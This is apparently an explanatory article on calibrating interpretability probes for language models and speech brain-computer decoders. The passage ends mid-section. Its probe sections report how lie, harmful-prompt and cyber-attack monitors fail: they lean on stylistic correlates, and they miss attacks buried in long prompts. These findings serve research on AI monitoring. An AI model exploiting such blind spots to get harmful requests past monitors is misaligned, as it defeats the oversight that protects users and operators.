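# Calibrating interpretability tools with labelled data, from speech decoding to language models

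## What calibrating an interpretability tool means

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers use its tools to infer from a network's internal activity what the network represents or will do. For example, they might infer that a language model represents a statement as false, or that a prompt contains an attack. Calibrating such a tool means fitting or testing it on cases where the right answer is already known.

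Each of those cases pairs a recording of internal activity with a label, the answer that counts as correct for that example. Neuroscientists use paired data like this to build speech decoders, which turn signals from a person's brain into words, and AI researchers use it to fit lie-detecting probes for language models. The procedure is nearly the same in both fields, but the quality of the labels and the meaning of a good score differ.

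### Activations and the linear probe

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them. Researchers call this list an activation. A single number in it rarely means anything on its own. But the later layers work only from these lists, so whatever the network has computed about the text so far must be somewhere in them.

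The simplest tool for reading an activation is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016):

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function converts w·h + b into a number p between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the label is "yes". Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is high for the pairs labelled "yes" and low for the rest. The target model, whose activations the probe reads, stays frozen. The probe is then scored on held-out pairs, which were not used in the fitting.

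In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) ran this routine on medical exam questions. They paired each of 500 questions once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. They gave every pair to four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, asked whether the answer was medically correct, and saved the activation at the last token of the question, before any reply. They fitted probes on 400 questions and tested them on the other 100. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.775 across the four models, a real but modest signal.

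### Where the labels come from

A label can come from the subject's own report, from an outside observer's check of the subject's behaviour, or from how the experimenter built the case.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked language models whether they believed the answers they had given to maths or film questions were correct. Lu took the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as each model's report. But a report is still behaviour, and the subject can be wrong about its own state, have a reason to misreport, or just lean towards "Yes". Lu grants that the replies may reflect the models' commitment to their earlier answers as much as any monitoring of correctness.

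Lu also scored the same answers with a program that compared the final number or the actor's name with an answer key, so the scores did not depend on the model's opinion of itself. But this kind of check records only what the model did, not why, so it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. Human checkers also make mistakes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had security experts label prompts as cyber-attacks or legitimate requests, and they still suspect that wrong labels account for some of their poor scores.

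Even when researchers construct the facts themselves, the labels may not match what the model represents. Mishra and colleagues knew which of their answers were wrong because they had put the wrong ones there, but the exam key doesn't establish whether a model with 2 billion parameters represents them as wrong. Construction can also leave traces that a probe picks up. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails to train a spam probe. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real emails. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, apparently because the probes had begun to fit the generating model's style.

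### What a good score leaves open

Suppose a probe called a "lie detector" scores well on held-out pairs. The score shows that the label can be predicted from the activation. It does not show whether the probe detects lying or something that correlated with lying in the data, or whether the network uses this information to produce its answer. These claims are easy to confuse, partly because a probe is named after its label.

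A probe may have learned the task by itself, with little help from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using activations from ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking that layer to 10 units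 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result: probes for parity (whether a running count is odd or even) were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% baseline. Other results are less clear. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, and disputes the assumption that the score comes from the probe alone. An activation carries information about which word it belongs to, so a probe that looks up a random tag by word is partly reading the activation.

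A larger limit is that high selectivity can't show whether a probe reads the target property or a correlate of it. Random labels are unrelated to both, so a probe that reads a correlate will fail on them just as a sound probe would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". When Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on shuffled labels, performance fell to an average of 0.488, which they took as confirmation that the signal was about correctness. But the probes trained on the real labels lost 0.21 AUROC on questions from another medical exam, and the researchers suspect that part of the signal comes from the structure of the dataset.

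Controls are more informative when they preserve the correlate that a probe might be detecting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether patching, or copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run, will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes still beat these control probes, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

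An input-only baseline, a classifier that sees the text but no activations, is a cruder check and often a more revealing one. If it does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this on probes that separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate, but a naive Bayes classifier that saw only counts of words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent ("How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread"). The probes still flagged most of these prompts as malicious, so their accuracy on them fell to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The training data largely explains this. All the malicious prompts in a set came from one collection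 and all the benign ones from another, so any difference in style between the two collections predicted the label.

Probes sometimes beat word counts by a wider margin. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adapts the word-count baseline to predict whether a safety classifier's verdict agrees with its deployer's policy. Across six comparisons, the baseline caught 7% to 56% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while the probe caught 29% to 81% and led by at least 21.6 percentage points each time. The probe's advantage also depends on when the activation was recorded. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, probes beat a text classifier modestly before the model had reasoned and substantially afterwards. This would be expected if the reasoning produces information that the prompt does not contain.

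A probe should also be compared with a baseline from the model's output. Mishra and colleagues asked each model whether an answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". On the two larger models, this baseline scored within 0.01 AUROC of the probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that output confidence beat hallucination probes in every model above 410 million parameters. In such cases, the probe can still give an earlier warning, before the model has written anything.

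Baselines catch surface correlates. Catching a correlate inside the model requires cases where the correlate and the property differ. Lu found such cases with the two kinds of label described above, comparing right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed (such as 197 for 14 × 14). A probe for correctness should rank the right answers higher. Lu used the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect answers as the probe direction, without any self-judgement labels, and tested directions from maths questions on film questions and vice versa. In all eight combinations of model and transfer, the probe ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. It tracked something closer to whether the model would stand by an answer than to whether the answer was true. The test covers only confident judgements from four models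 of up to 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't estimate how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

Whether a network uses the information that a probe reads is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. Elazar and colleagues fitted linear probes for properties such as part of speech, erased the directions the probes had found, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Properties that probes could decode well did not necessarily matter much for those predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues, however, improved a model's performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement by nudging its activations in the direction a probe indicated. More recently, *Detection Without Correction* reports steering seven models along directions from hallucination probes, with a correction rate of 0% in every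 model. Failed steering is only weak evidence that a network does not use the information, since the network could use it in a form that steering does not reach. But it does show that we cannot assume a probe that detects a property will also provide a way to control it.

How much of this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants an alarm can use a correlate as long as the correlation holds, but a correlate isn't enough to say what a model believes.

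### Confidence, base rates and distribution shift

Calibration also has a narrower sense, confidence calibration, which concerns the numbers that a tool attaches to its answers. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues put it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

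$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers. It gives 60 with 80% confidence, and 60% of those are right. It gives the other 40 with 30% confidence, and 30% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. A low ECE does not prove that a tool is useful. In this example 48 of the 100 answers are right, so a tool that assigned 48% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence values would not help a user decide which answers to trust.

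Good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues had an average ECE of 0.341, while practitioners usually want less than 0.05. Platt scaling, which adjusts the raw score with a second small logistic formula fitted on held-out data, cut this to 0.135. Linear probes can be better calibrated than this. Those in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) had ECEs of 0.010 or less on all four kinds of text in a small test.

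Test results can also mislead when the base rate, the share of cases that are positive, differs between the test set and the setting where the tool will be used. Suppose a detector catches 95% of positive cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of negative ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 99% of its alarms are right. If only 1 case in 1,000 is positive, then 100,000 cases include 100 positives, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 negatives, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are right. For half its alarms to be right at this base rate, its false-positive rate would have to drop to just under 0.1%.

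Balanced test sets are still common because they make probes easy to compare. Tyagi and Heimersheim use one, but also report a stricter measure, the share of positives caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. If lies or sabotage occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a 1% false-positive rate is still about ten times too high by the standard just given. Kramár and colleagues set their alarm threshold with real traffic in mind, weighting a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

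The same team ran into distribution shift, a difference between the cases a tool was calibrated on and the cases it is used on. Their plain linear probe, trained on short prompts, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts. The probe averages its score over all tokens, so a few harmful lines barely affect the score when they are surrounded by a lot of harmless code. A more elaborate probe, trained on long prompts as well as short ones, missed 1.34%, but training it took 22 times the resources.

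Some shifts reduce a probe's performance much more than others, and Mishra and colleagues are unusual in having measured them separately. Rewriting the exam questions as clinical notes, patients' queries or internet slang lowered their probes' AUROC by 0.095 on average. Moving to medical specialties that were absent from the training data lowered it by 0.031. Moving to other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 for one and 0.21 for another, and putting the harder collection's questions into the familiar format did not help. *Legible Failures* (2026), which studies errors in which a model mixes up which fact in its prompt belongs to which entity, reports more encouraging results. A frozen probe still outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. However, each of those shifts changed only one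 thing, whereas several things usually change together in real use.

### What good paired data needs

Calibration first requires labels that are correct about the property the tool is named for. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to detect dishonesty rather than ignorance. They used a benchmark that asks the model a neutral question and then asks again under pressure to give a false answer, and they kept only the questions the model had answered correctly the first time. This makes it hard to attribute a false answer under pressure to a lack of knowledge.

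The data also need variation that separates the property from its correlates. If every lie in a dataset is also a long answer, more data of the same kind can't show whether a probe detects lying or length. The dataset needs long truths and short lies as well. Lu sampled eight answers to each question to collect enough conflicts between correctness and self-judgement, and got 249 to 2,146 for each model and subject. Kramár and colleagues trained on "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach worked.

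The labelled data also needs to cover the cases in which the tool will be used. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) compares good probing data to software engineers' diagnostic suites, which deliberately test a program's corner cases. Even partial coverage helps. Mishra and colleagues lost 0.095 AUROC on unfamiliar writing styles, and recovered 0.061 of it by training on a mix of all four styles. Coverage may be impossible for rare misbehaviour, because the positive cases that matter most are the ones nobody has caught yet.

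Last, the held-out tests should use a different kind of data from the training data, not just a random slice of it. Even with a random slice, picking the best layer by its score on the test set makes the probe look better than it is, so *Why2Speak* chose layers using only the training data. But a random slice, however carefully used, would not have exposed the weakness of the malicious-prompt probes of Wang and colleagues. One probe, on Llama 3.1 70B, was 99.4% accurate on the 20% of prompts held back from the two collections used for training, but it recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection it had not seen.

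## Decoding attempted speech from the brain

The most accurate decoders built from paired data are for speech. A speech brain-computer interface records brain activity while someone who can no longer speak intelligibly tries to talk, and turns the signals into text. In 2023, the best system with a general English vocabulary made about 24 errors per 100 words. By 2026, the error rate was below 1 per 100 words, at least for one man and for sentences that researchers had chosen for him.

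### The cued sentence as a label

In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) worked with a woman known as T12, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. She could still make sounds and move her mouth a little, but her speech was unintelligible. Surgeons had implanted four small grids of 64 electrodes each in her brain. Two were in area 6v, part of the premotor cortex, and two were in area 44, part of Broca's area.

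The team first checked whether the electrodes recorded information about speech. They cued T12 to make a single mouth or face movement, say a word, or say a phoneme, one of the 39 sounds from which the system builds English words. They then used a simple classifier to identify the cue from one second of her brain activity. With signals from area 6v, it picked the right movement out of 33 in 92% of trials, the right phoneme out of 39 in 62%, and the right word out of 50 in 94%. With signals from area 44, its accuracy was below 12% on all three tasks, even though area 44 is part of Broca's area, which neuroscientists have traditionally tied to speech production. The researchers left area 44 out of the rest of the study.

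They then moved on to whole sentences. A monitor showed T12 a sentence, she prepared to say it, and after a "go" signal she tried to say it while the electrodes recorded. The sentence on the screen was the label for the recording, so nobody had to interpret her sounds. She attempted between 260 and 480 sentences at the start of each test day, which took about 41 minutes. The sentences came from a collection of transcribed telephone conversations. By the last day, the training set held 10,850 sentences.

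### From electrical signals to words

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Software divides each electrode's recording into 20-millisecond bins and computes two numbers per bin. The first is how many times the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly counts nearby spikes. The second is the signal's power at the high frequencies where spikes show up. The 128 electrodes in area 6v therefore give 256 numbers per bin, which the decoder takes as input, much as a probe takes an activation.

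The features go into a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. Every 80 milliseconds, the network outputs a probability for each phoneme, for the silence between words, and for a "blank" symbol meaning no new output.

Training this network is harder than training a probe, because the label is incomplete. The cued sentence fixes which phonemes T12 attempted and in what order, but not when she attempted each one. With an ordinary speaker, researchers could find the timings in the audio. T12's audio was unintelligible, and the participant studied by Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, attempted her sentences in silence. Both teams used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method from automatic speech recognition.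 It adds up the probabilities of all the timings that would produce the right phonemes in the right order:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in A(y)} \; \prod_{t} p_t(\pi_t)$$

Here x is the recording and y is the phoneme sequence of the cued sentence. Each π is a possible timing that assigns a symbol to every time step, and p_t(π_t) is the probability the network gives that symbol at step t. The set A(y) contains every π that becomes y after merging repeated symbols and then deleting blanks. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log P(y | x).

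The word "hi" has two phonemes, HH and AY. If the recording lasts only three steps, five timings give the right answer: HH-HH-AY, HH-AY-AY, HH-AY-blank, HH-blank-AY and blank-HH-AY. Suppose the network's probabilities at the three steps are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for HH; 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 for AY; and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 for the blank. Multiplying the probabilities across the steps gives 0.168, 0.168, 0.048, 0.224 and 0.021 for the five timings, which add up to 0.629. Training raises this total without anyone having to decide which timing was the real one. The blank also lets the network output the same phoneme twice in a row, since repeats merge only when no blank separates them.

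Multiplying the probabilities across steps treats each step's symbol as independent of the others once the recording is given, so CTC itself can't represent which phoneme sequences make English words. A language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words, adds that information. Willett and colleagues used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A search program looks for the sentence with the best combined score from the phoneme probabilities and the language model. If the phoneme network rates a string that isn't a word as slightly more likely than any real word, the search can still choose the word that was probably meant.

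### Measuring the errors

The standard score is the word error rate. One counts the smallest number of word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the decoded sentence from the correct one, and divides by the number of words in the correct sentence (N):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

In one example from Metzger and colleagues, the participant attempted "Is she a friend of yours" and the system produced "I see afraid of yours". The system replaced three words ("Is" with "I", "she" with "see", "a" with "afraid") and dropped "friend", so the word error rate is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 67%.

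The score counts every wrong word equally. Decoding "No tell me why" as "So tell me why" gives an error rate of 25%, and so does decoding "You have no right to keep us here" as "You have no right to be out here", although a listener would recover from the first mistake much more easily. The average also doesn't show how unevenly errors are spread across sentences. In the same test, about 45% of sentences were decoded perfectly, while roughly 15% had error rates above 67%.

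The word error rate depends on the language model as well as the decoder, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the decoder reads the brain well. The phoneme error rate applies the same formula to the network's raw phonemes, before the language model is involved. In T12's tests with a 50-word vocabulary, the phoneme error rate was 21.4% but the word error rate was only 9.1%, because with so few words to choose from, a rough idea of the phonemes is usually enough to pick the right one. With 125,000 words, the phoneme error rate was slightly lower (19.7%) but the word error rate was much higher (23.8%). When the researchers later reprocessed the same phoneme output with a better language model, that word error rate fell to 17.4%.

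The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. *Decoding the decoder* (Olak, Boccato and Ferrante, 2026) replaced the CTC network with one that generates phonemes one after another, using the whole recording and the phonemes it has already produced. On T12's data, the new system had a phoneme error rate of 14.3%, compared with 15.34% for an earlier system by Li and colleagues. But the new system's word error rate was 19.4% at best, compared with 5.77% for the earlier system, which used larger language models and combined the outputs of several decoders. The word error rate matters more to someone who wants to talk, but the phoneme error rate is more direct evidence of how much about speech the recordings contain.

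But the language model accounts for only part of the system's accuracy. When Metzger and colleagues removed both the language model and the restriction to real words, the phoneme error rate rose from 18.5% to 29.4%. The system still decoded most phonemes correctly, and both error rates were far lower than its error rate on recordings scrambled in time.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Willett and colleagues tested their decoder live, on sentences that were not in the training data. They also tested it while T12 mouthed the words silently, which she found less tiring. The error rates rose slightly, from 9.1% to 11.2% with 50 words and from 23.8% to 24.7% with 125,000. She averaged 62 words a minute. The previous record for any brain-computer interface was 18, for decoded handwriting, and natural conversation runs at about 160. The researchers thought a 24% error rate was probably too high for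 everyday use.

Metzger and colleagues published on the same day and got similar results from a different kind of recording. Their participant, a 47-year-old woman, had lost her speech to a brainstem stroke more than 18 years earlier. She had a sheet of 253 electrodes on the surface of her speech cortex, rather than electrodes that enter the brain tissue. The team collected 9,506 attempted sentences over 13 days. On 249 new sentences, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, the median word error rate was 25.5%. The median speed was 78 words a minute, compared with about 14 using her usual head-tracking device. In later simulations on the same recordings, a vocabulary of 39,378 words raised the error rate only to 27.6%. One can't use these numbers to rank the two systems, because Metzger's error rate is a median over blocks of about ten sentences, the other study's pools all the words, and the vocabularies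 differ.

The next system needed far less data than the two from 2023, which had each needed about 17 hours of recordings to reach a word error rate of roughly 25%. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, known as T15, who had 256 electrodes in areas of the cortex that control speech movements. On the first day of use, 25 days after surgery, he attempted 213 sentences in 30 minutes. After training on those, the decoder had a word error rate of 0.44% with a 50-word vocabulary. The team left the first live block out of the evaluation because T15 cried with joy when the right words appeared and everyone stopped to celebrate. In the next session he attempted 260 more sentences over 1.4 hours, and the error rate with a 125,000-word vocabulary was 9.8%. By session 15 it had fallen to 2.5%, and it stayed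 near that level through session 84, more than eight months after the implant.

Because each study had only one participant, nobody can separate the causes of this improvement. T15 had twice as many electrodes in the relevant cortex as T12. When Willett and colleagues varied the number of electrodes in T12's data, each doubling multiplied the word error rate by about 0.57. At that rate, doubling the electrodes would lower T12's error rate from 23.8% to 13.6%, so the extra electrodes alone can't explain T15's 2.5%. The decoding methods and language models had also improved, T15 spoke at about 32 words a minute, half T12's speed, and the two participants' brains and diseases differed.

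Most of the progress in 2025 came from reanalysing recordings from these same two people. In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace the chain of separately trained parts with BIT, a single network that goes from brain signals to sentences. They first trained it without labels on 367 hours of recordings, about 98 from people and 269 from monkeys doing movement tasks. They hid stretches of each recording and trained the network to fill them in. They then trained it on cued sentences to predict phonemes with CTC. Finally, they connected it to a small language model already trained on audio, and trained the two together to write out the sentence.

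On held-out sentences from T12, BIT had a word error rate of 10.22%, compared with 24.69% for the best earlier end-to-end system. BIT reached this with an ensemble, in which a language model merges the outputs of several trained copies. A single copy scored 15.67%. The older design, with separate phoneme and language stages, still does better. A standard recurrent network followed by a language model scored 9.76% on the same sentences, and an ensemble using BIT's pretrained network in the older design scored 5.10%. On T15's sentences, BIT scored 7.76% end to end and 1.76% in the older design. Pretraining on unlabelled recordings clearly helped, but the evidence for end-to-end decoding is much weaker so far.

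These scores deserve some trust because they come from a public competition whose organisers keep the correct sentences hidden. But they were all measured on recordings, not in live use. BIT processes a whole recording at once, using later signals to interpret earlier ones, so it would need changes before anyone could use it to talk in real time.

The best live result again comes from T15. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, replaced the recurrent network in his decoder with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and reached 99.2% word accuracy on prompted sentences with the 125,000-word vocabulary. Only the last three benchmark sessions used the new network, each with 50 to 200 test sentences. Speaking style mattered more for T15 than it had for T12. Across the benchmark sessions,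 accuracy was above 99% when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed the words silently, at about 50 words a minute.

By then T15 was using the system at home without researchers present. He used it for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job with it. This is strong evidence that the decoder works for him. It is much less certain how well it would work for others, because almost all the human studies of implanted interfaces that Hahn and colleagues (2025) survey had only one or two participants.

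### Drift and recalibration

A decoder usually becomes less accurate over several days, because the recorded signals change even when the person is attempting the same sentence. This is the kind of distribution shift that lowers the scores of probes, though here the shift is continual. When Willett and colleagues decoded a day's sentences with a network that had no training data from that day, the word error rate was 30%, compared with 23.8% for the live system. Signals also change within a day. Testing on sentences recorded closer in time to the training sentences cut the error rate from 17.4% to 11.8% in an offline analysis with the improved language model.

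One remedy is to give each day its own small correction and share the rest of the network. Willett and colleagues trained a separate input layer for every recording day, which transforms the features before they reach the shared layers. They also rescaled each feature continually, using its recent average and spread. Olak and colleagues extended the daily correction. For a list of features x recorded on day d, theirs computes

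$$\hat{x} = \phi\big(g_d\,(W_d x + b_d) + (1 - g_d)\,(\gamma_d \odot x + \beta_d)\big)$$

The matrix W_d and the offsets b_d can mix all the features, while γ_d and β_d only scale and shift each feature separately. The number g_d, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these two transformations. φ is a smooth nonlinear function, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training fits the parameters for each day. Removing the correction raised the word error rate by 4.4 percentage points, and replacing it with a simpler linear correction raised the rate by 2.6 points.

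The obvious weakness is that a new day has no fitted correction yet. To measure the effect, Olak and colleagues applied the correction from day 21 to days 22 to 24. Performance fell by at most about 2 points when the shared network had also trained on those later days. When it had not, the drop started at about 6 points and grew to between 10 and 13 over the three days. Most of the loss seems to come from signals the shared network was not trained on, and a better daily correction may not be enough to undo it. However, three test days from one person are weak evidence of how fast the loss grows.

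The direct solution is to collect new labelled pairs, which takes the user's time. T12's daily routine of recording and retraining took 140 minutes on average, including breaks. T15 needed much less time. On 29 days in 2023 and 2024 he used his system only for his own purposes, and he asked for recalibration three times, when he noticed more errors than usual. Each recalibration took about 7.5 minutes, during which he attempted to say 20 sentences shown on the screen.

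Software can also produce new labels while the person uses the device. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn et al., 2023) does this for an interface that decodes attempted handwriting. A language model corrects the decoded text, and the software retrains the decoder with the CTC loss, using the corrected text as the label (a "pseudo-label"). If the decoder outputs "some coffre", the language model changes it to "some coffee", and the decoder trains on the recording paired with "some coffee". In a 403-day test with one participant, accuracy stayed at about 94%.

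A decoder can learn from its own output once a language model has corrected it, because the corrections add information that the decoder lacked about which strings are plausible English. The method fails when the wrong sentence is also plausible. For example, Metzger and colleagues list an error in which "You got your wish" was decoded as "You get your wish". A language model is unlikely to correct this, and retraining on it would reinforce the mistake.

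The speaker can catch such errors. In the 2024 system, T15 used an eye tracker to mark each finished sentence as correct, mostly correct or incorrect, and the software fine-tuned the decoder on the ones he had marked correct. Only he knows what he meant to say, but this training data contains only sentences that the decoder already handles. The 2026 system also lets him repair the text. He repaired 23,566 sentences, changing 12.7% of the words in them, which adds the training examples that confirmation alone leaves out. That system also recalibrates continuously in the background, with little or no time set aside for it.

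The recording method also affects how much recalibration a decoder needs. Metzger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 26 code words ("alpha", "bravo" and so on) from surface-electrode recordings, then stopped updating it. Its accuracy averaged 96.8% over the next 19 sessions and remained high after a 61-day break. Choosing among 26 words is much easier than decoding free sentences, so this doesn't show that a sentence decoder would have been as stable without updates.

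### Training targets for a silent speaker

A participant's silence causes little trouble when decoding to text, because the cued sentence gives the phonemes and CTC doesn't need to be told when each one was attempted. Producing an audible voice is harder, because the natural training target would be a recording of the participant saying the sentence, and no such recording exists.

Metzger and colleagues used other voices as stand-ins for the participant's. They recruited a speaker to read two smaller sets of everyday phrases aloud, and generated audio for the 1,024-word set with text-to-speech software. They ran this audio through HuBERT, a network trained on speech recordings, to convert it into sequences of discrete sound units. The decoder learned to predict these units, drawn from a set of 100, from the brain signals. It was again trained with CTC, so the stand-in audio didn't have to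 match the timing of the participant's silent attempts. Another network turned the predicted units back into sound. Offline, the team also converted the result into an imitation of the participant's own voice, using a short recording from before her stroke.

The stand-in is a good label for what she was trying to say, but not for her intended delivery. If she attempted a sentence slowly or with a questioning tone, the target still had the rhythm and melody of the other voice.

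T12's speech is unintelligible, but the audio preserves roughly when she started and stopped and how loud she was. When Olak and colleagues trained their network to predict some acoustic measurements of that audio as well as the phonemes, its phoneme error rate fell from 14.8% to 14.6%. In a recurrent network trained with CTC, the rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both differences are about the size of the variation between repeated training runs.

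### Why the labels are good

The participants in these studies want the decoder to work and have nothing to gain from attempting a sentence other than the one on the screen, so the cue is a reliable but imperfect record of what they intended to say. Card and colleagues note that able-bodied people make errors on 1–2% of words when they read a paragraph aloud. The decoder's measured error rate is below 1%, so if T15 makes errors about as often as able-bodied readers do, some of the decoder's remaining "errors" may be cases where it correctly decoded what he attempted and the label was wrong.

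Phonemes also suit the method as output units. A decoder could not learn a vocabulary of 125,000 words one word at a time from 10,000 sentences, but it can learn the 39 phonemes, because every sentence contains many of them. Once it has learned them, it can also produce words that never appeared in its training data, as T15's decoder did.

Scientists also know how people make these phonemes with the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, so they can check a decoder against something other than its labels. Willett and colleagues extracted from their trained network the pattern of brain activity that most strongly indicated each phoneme. They then compared the similarities between the consonant patterns with the similarities between an able-bodied speaker's mouth movements for the same consonants. The correlation was 0.61, far above what they got by shuffling the phoneme labels. The vowel patterns also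 corresponded to the height of the tongue and how far forward it sits. When the decoder confused two phonemes, they tended to be ones that people articulate in similar ways. A decoder that relied on some accident of the experiment would not be expected to show this structure. This makes the comparison a stronger check than a held-out score, but it is possible only because scientists already understood the anatomy of speech.

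The label also describes something close to what the electrodes measure, because the electrodes sit in cortex that controls speech movements and the participants are trying to make those movements. Imagined speech is harder to decode, partly because the link between the label and the recorded activity is weaker.

### When the speaker chooses the words

When T15 talks freely, there is no prompt on a screen to check the decoded sentence against, so the labels are less reliable. In 2024, Card and colleagues worked out what he had intended partly by asking him after the session. The word error rate was 3.7% for the 925 conversational sentences whose intended wording they could establish, compared with 2.5% for prompted sentences. But he produced more than 22,000 sentences in conversation, and those 925 may well have been easier than the rest. T15 rated nearly all of his conversational sentences,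 marking 52.9% of them as correct and 32.3% as mostly correct.

The home-use data from 2026 is much larger and looks similar. Of 183,060 sentences, 53.3% were right immediately, T15 corrected another 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% as mostly correct. Card and colleagues had told him to mark a sentence as correct only if every word was exactly right, including singular and plural. Fewer sentences were right immediately than the benchmark scores would predict. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word had an independent 3.5% chance of being wrong, which is the benchmark rate for silent speech, about 68% of sentences of that length would be perfect. Uneven sentence lengths or clustered errors would raise that share. The error rate in daily life was therefore probably higher than in the tests. Card and colleagues found that fatigue, speaking rate, sentence length and topic all affected accuracy.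 A summary from Nature Asia (2026) also lists consistent accuracy in natural conversation as something that still needs work.

Ratings such as "mostly correct" are difficult for anyone but T15 to check, because only he knows what he was trying to say. One sentence he gave that rating reads "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

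## Decoding inner and heard speech, where labels are weaker

When T15 attempts a cued sentence, researchers can see and hear him trying. When he only imagines saying it, they cannot observe whether he did, when he started or which words he imagined. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) describes this as a particular difficulty of imagined speech. Imagined speech produces no sound to check a decoder against, and its brain signals are often less distinct and less closely tied to a particular moment.

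### Imagined sentences

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with electrodes in motor cortex: T12, T15, T16 (a woman who had had a brainstem stroke) and T17 (a man with ALS who could move only his eyes). Participants tried to say one of seven short words aloud, mouthed it, heard it, read it silently, or imagined it in one of three ways, such as imagining the mouth movements or the sound. A simple classifier predicted the word from half a second of brain activity, and chance accuracy was 14.3%.

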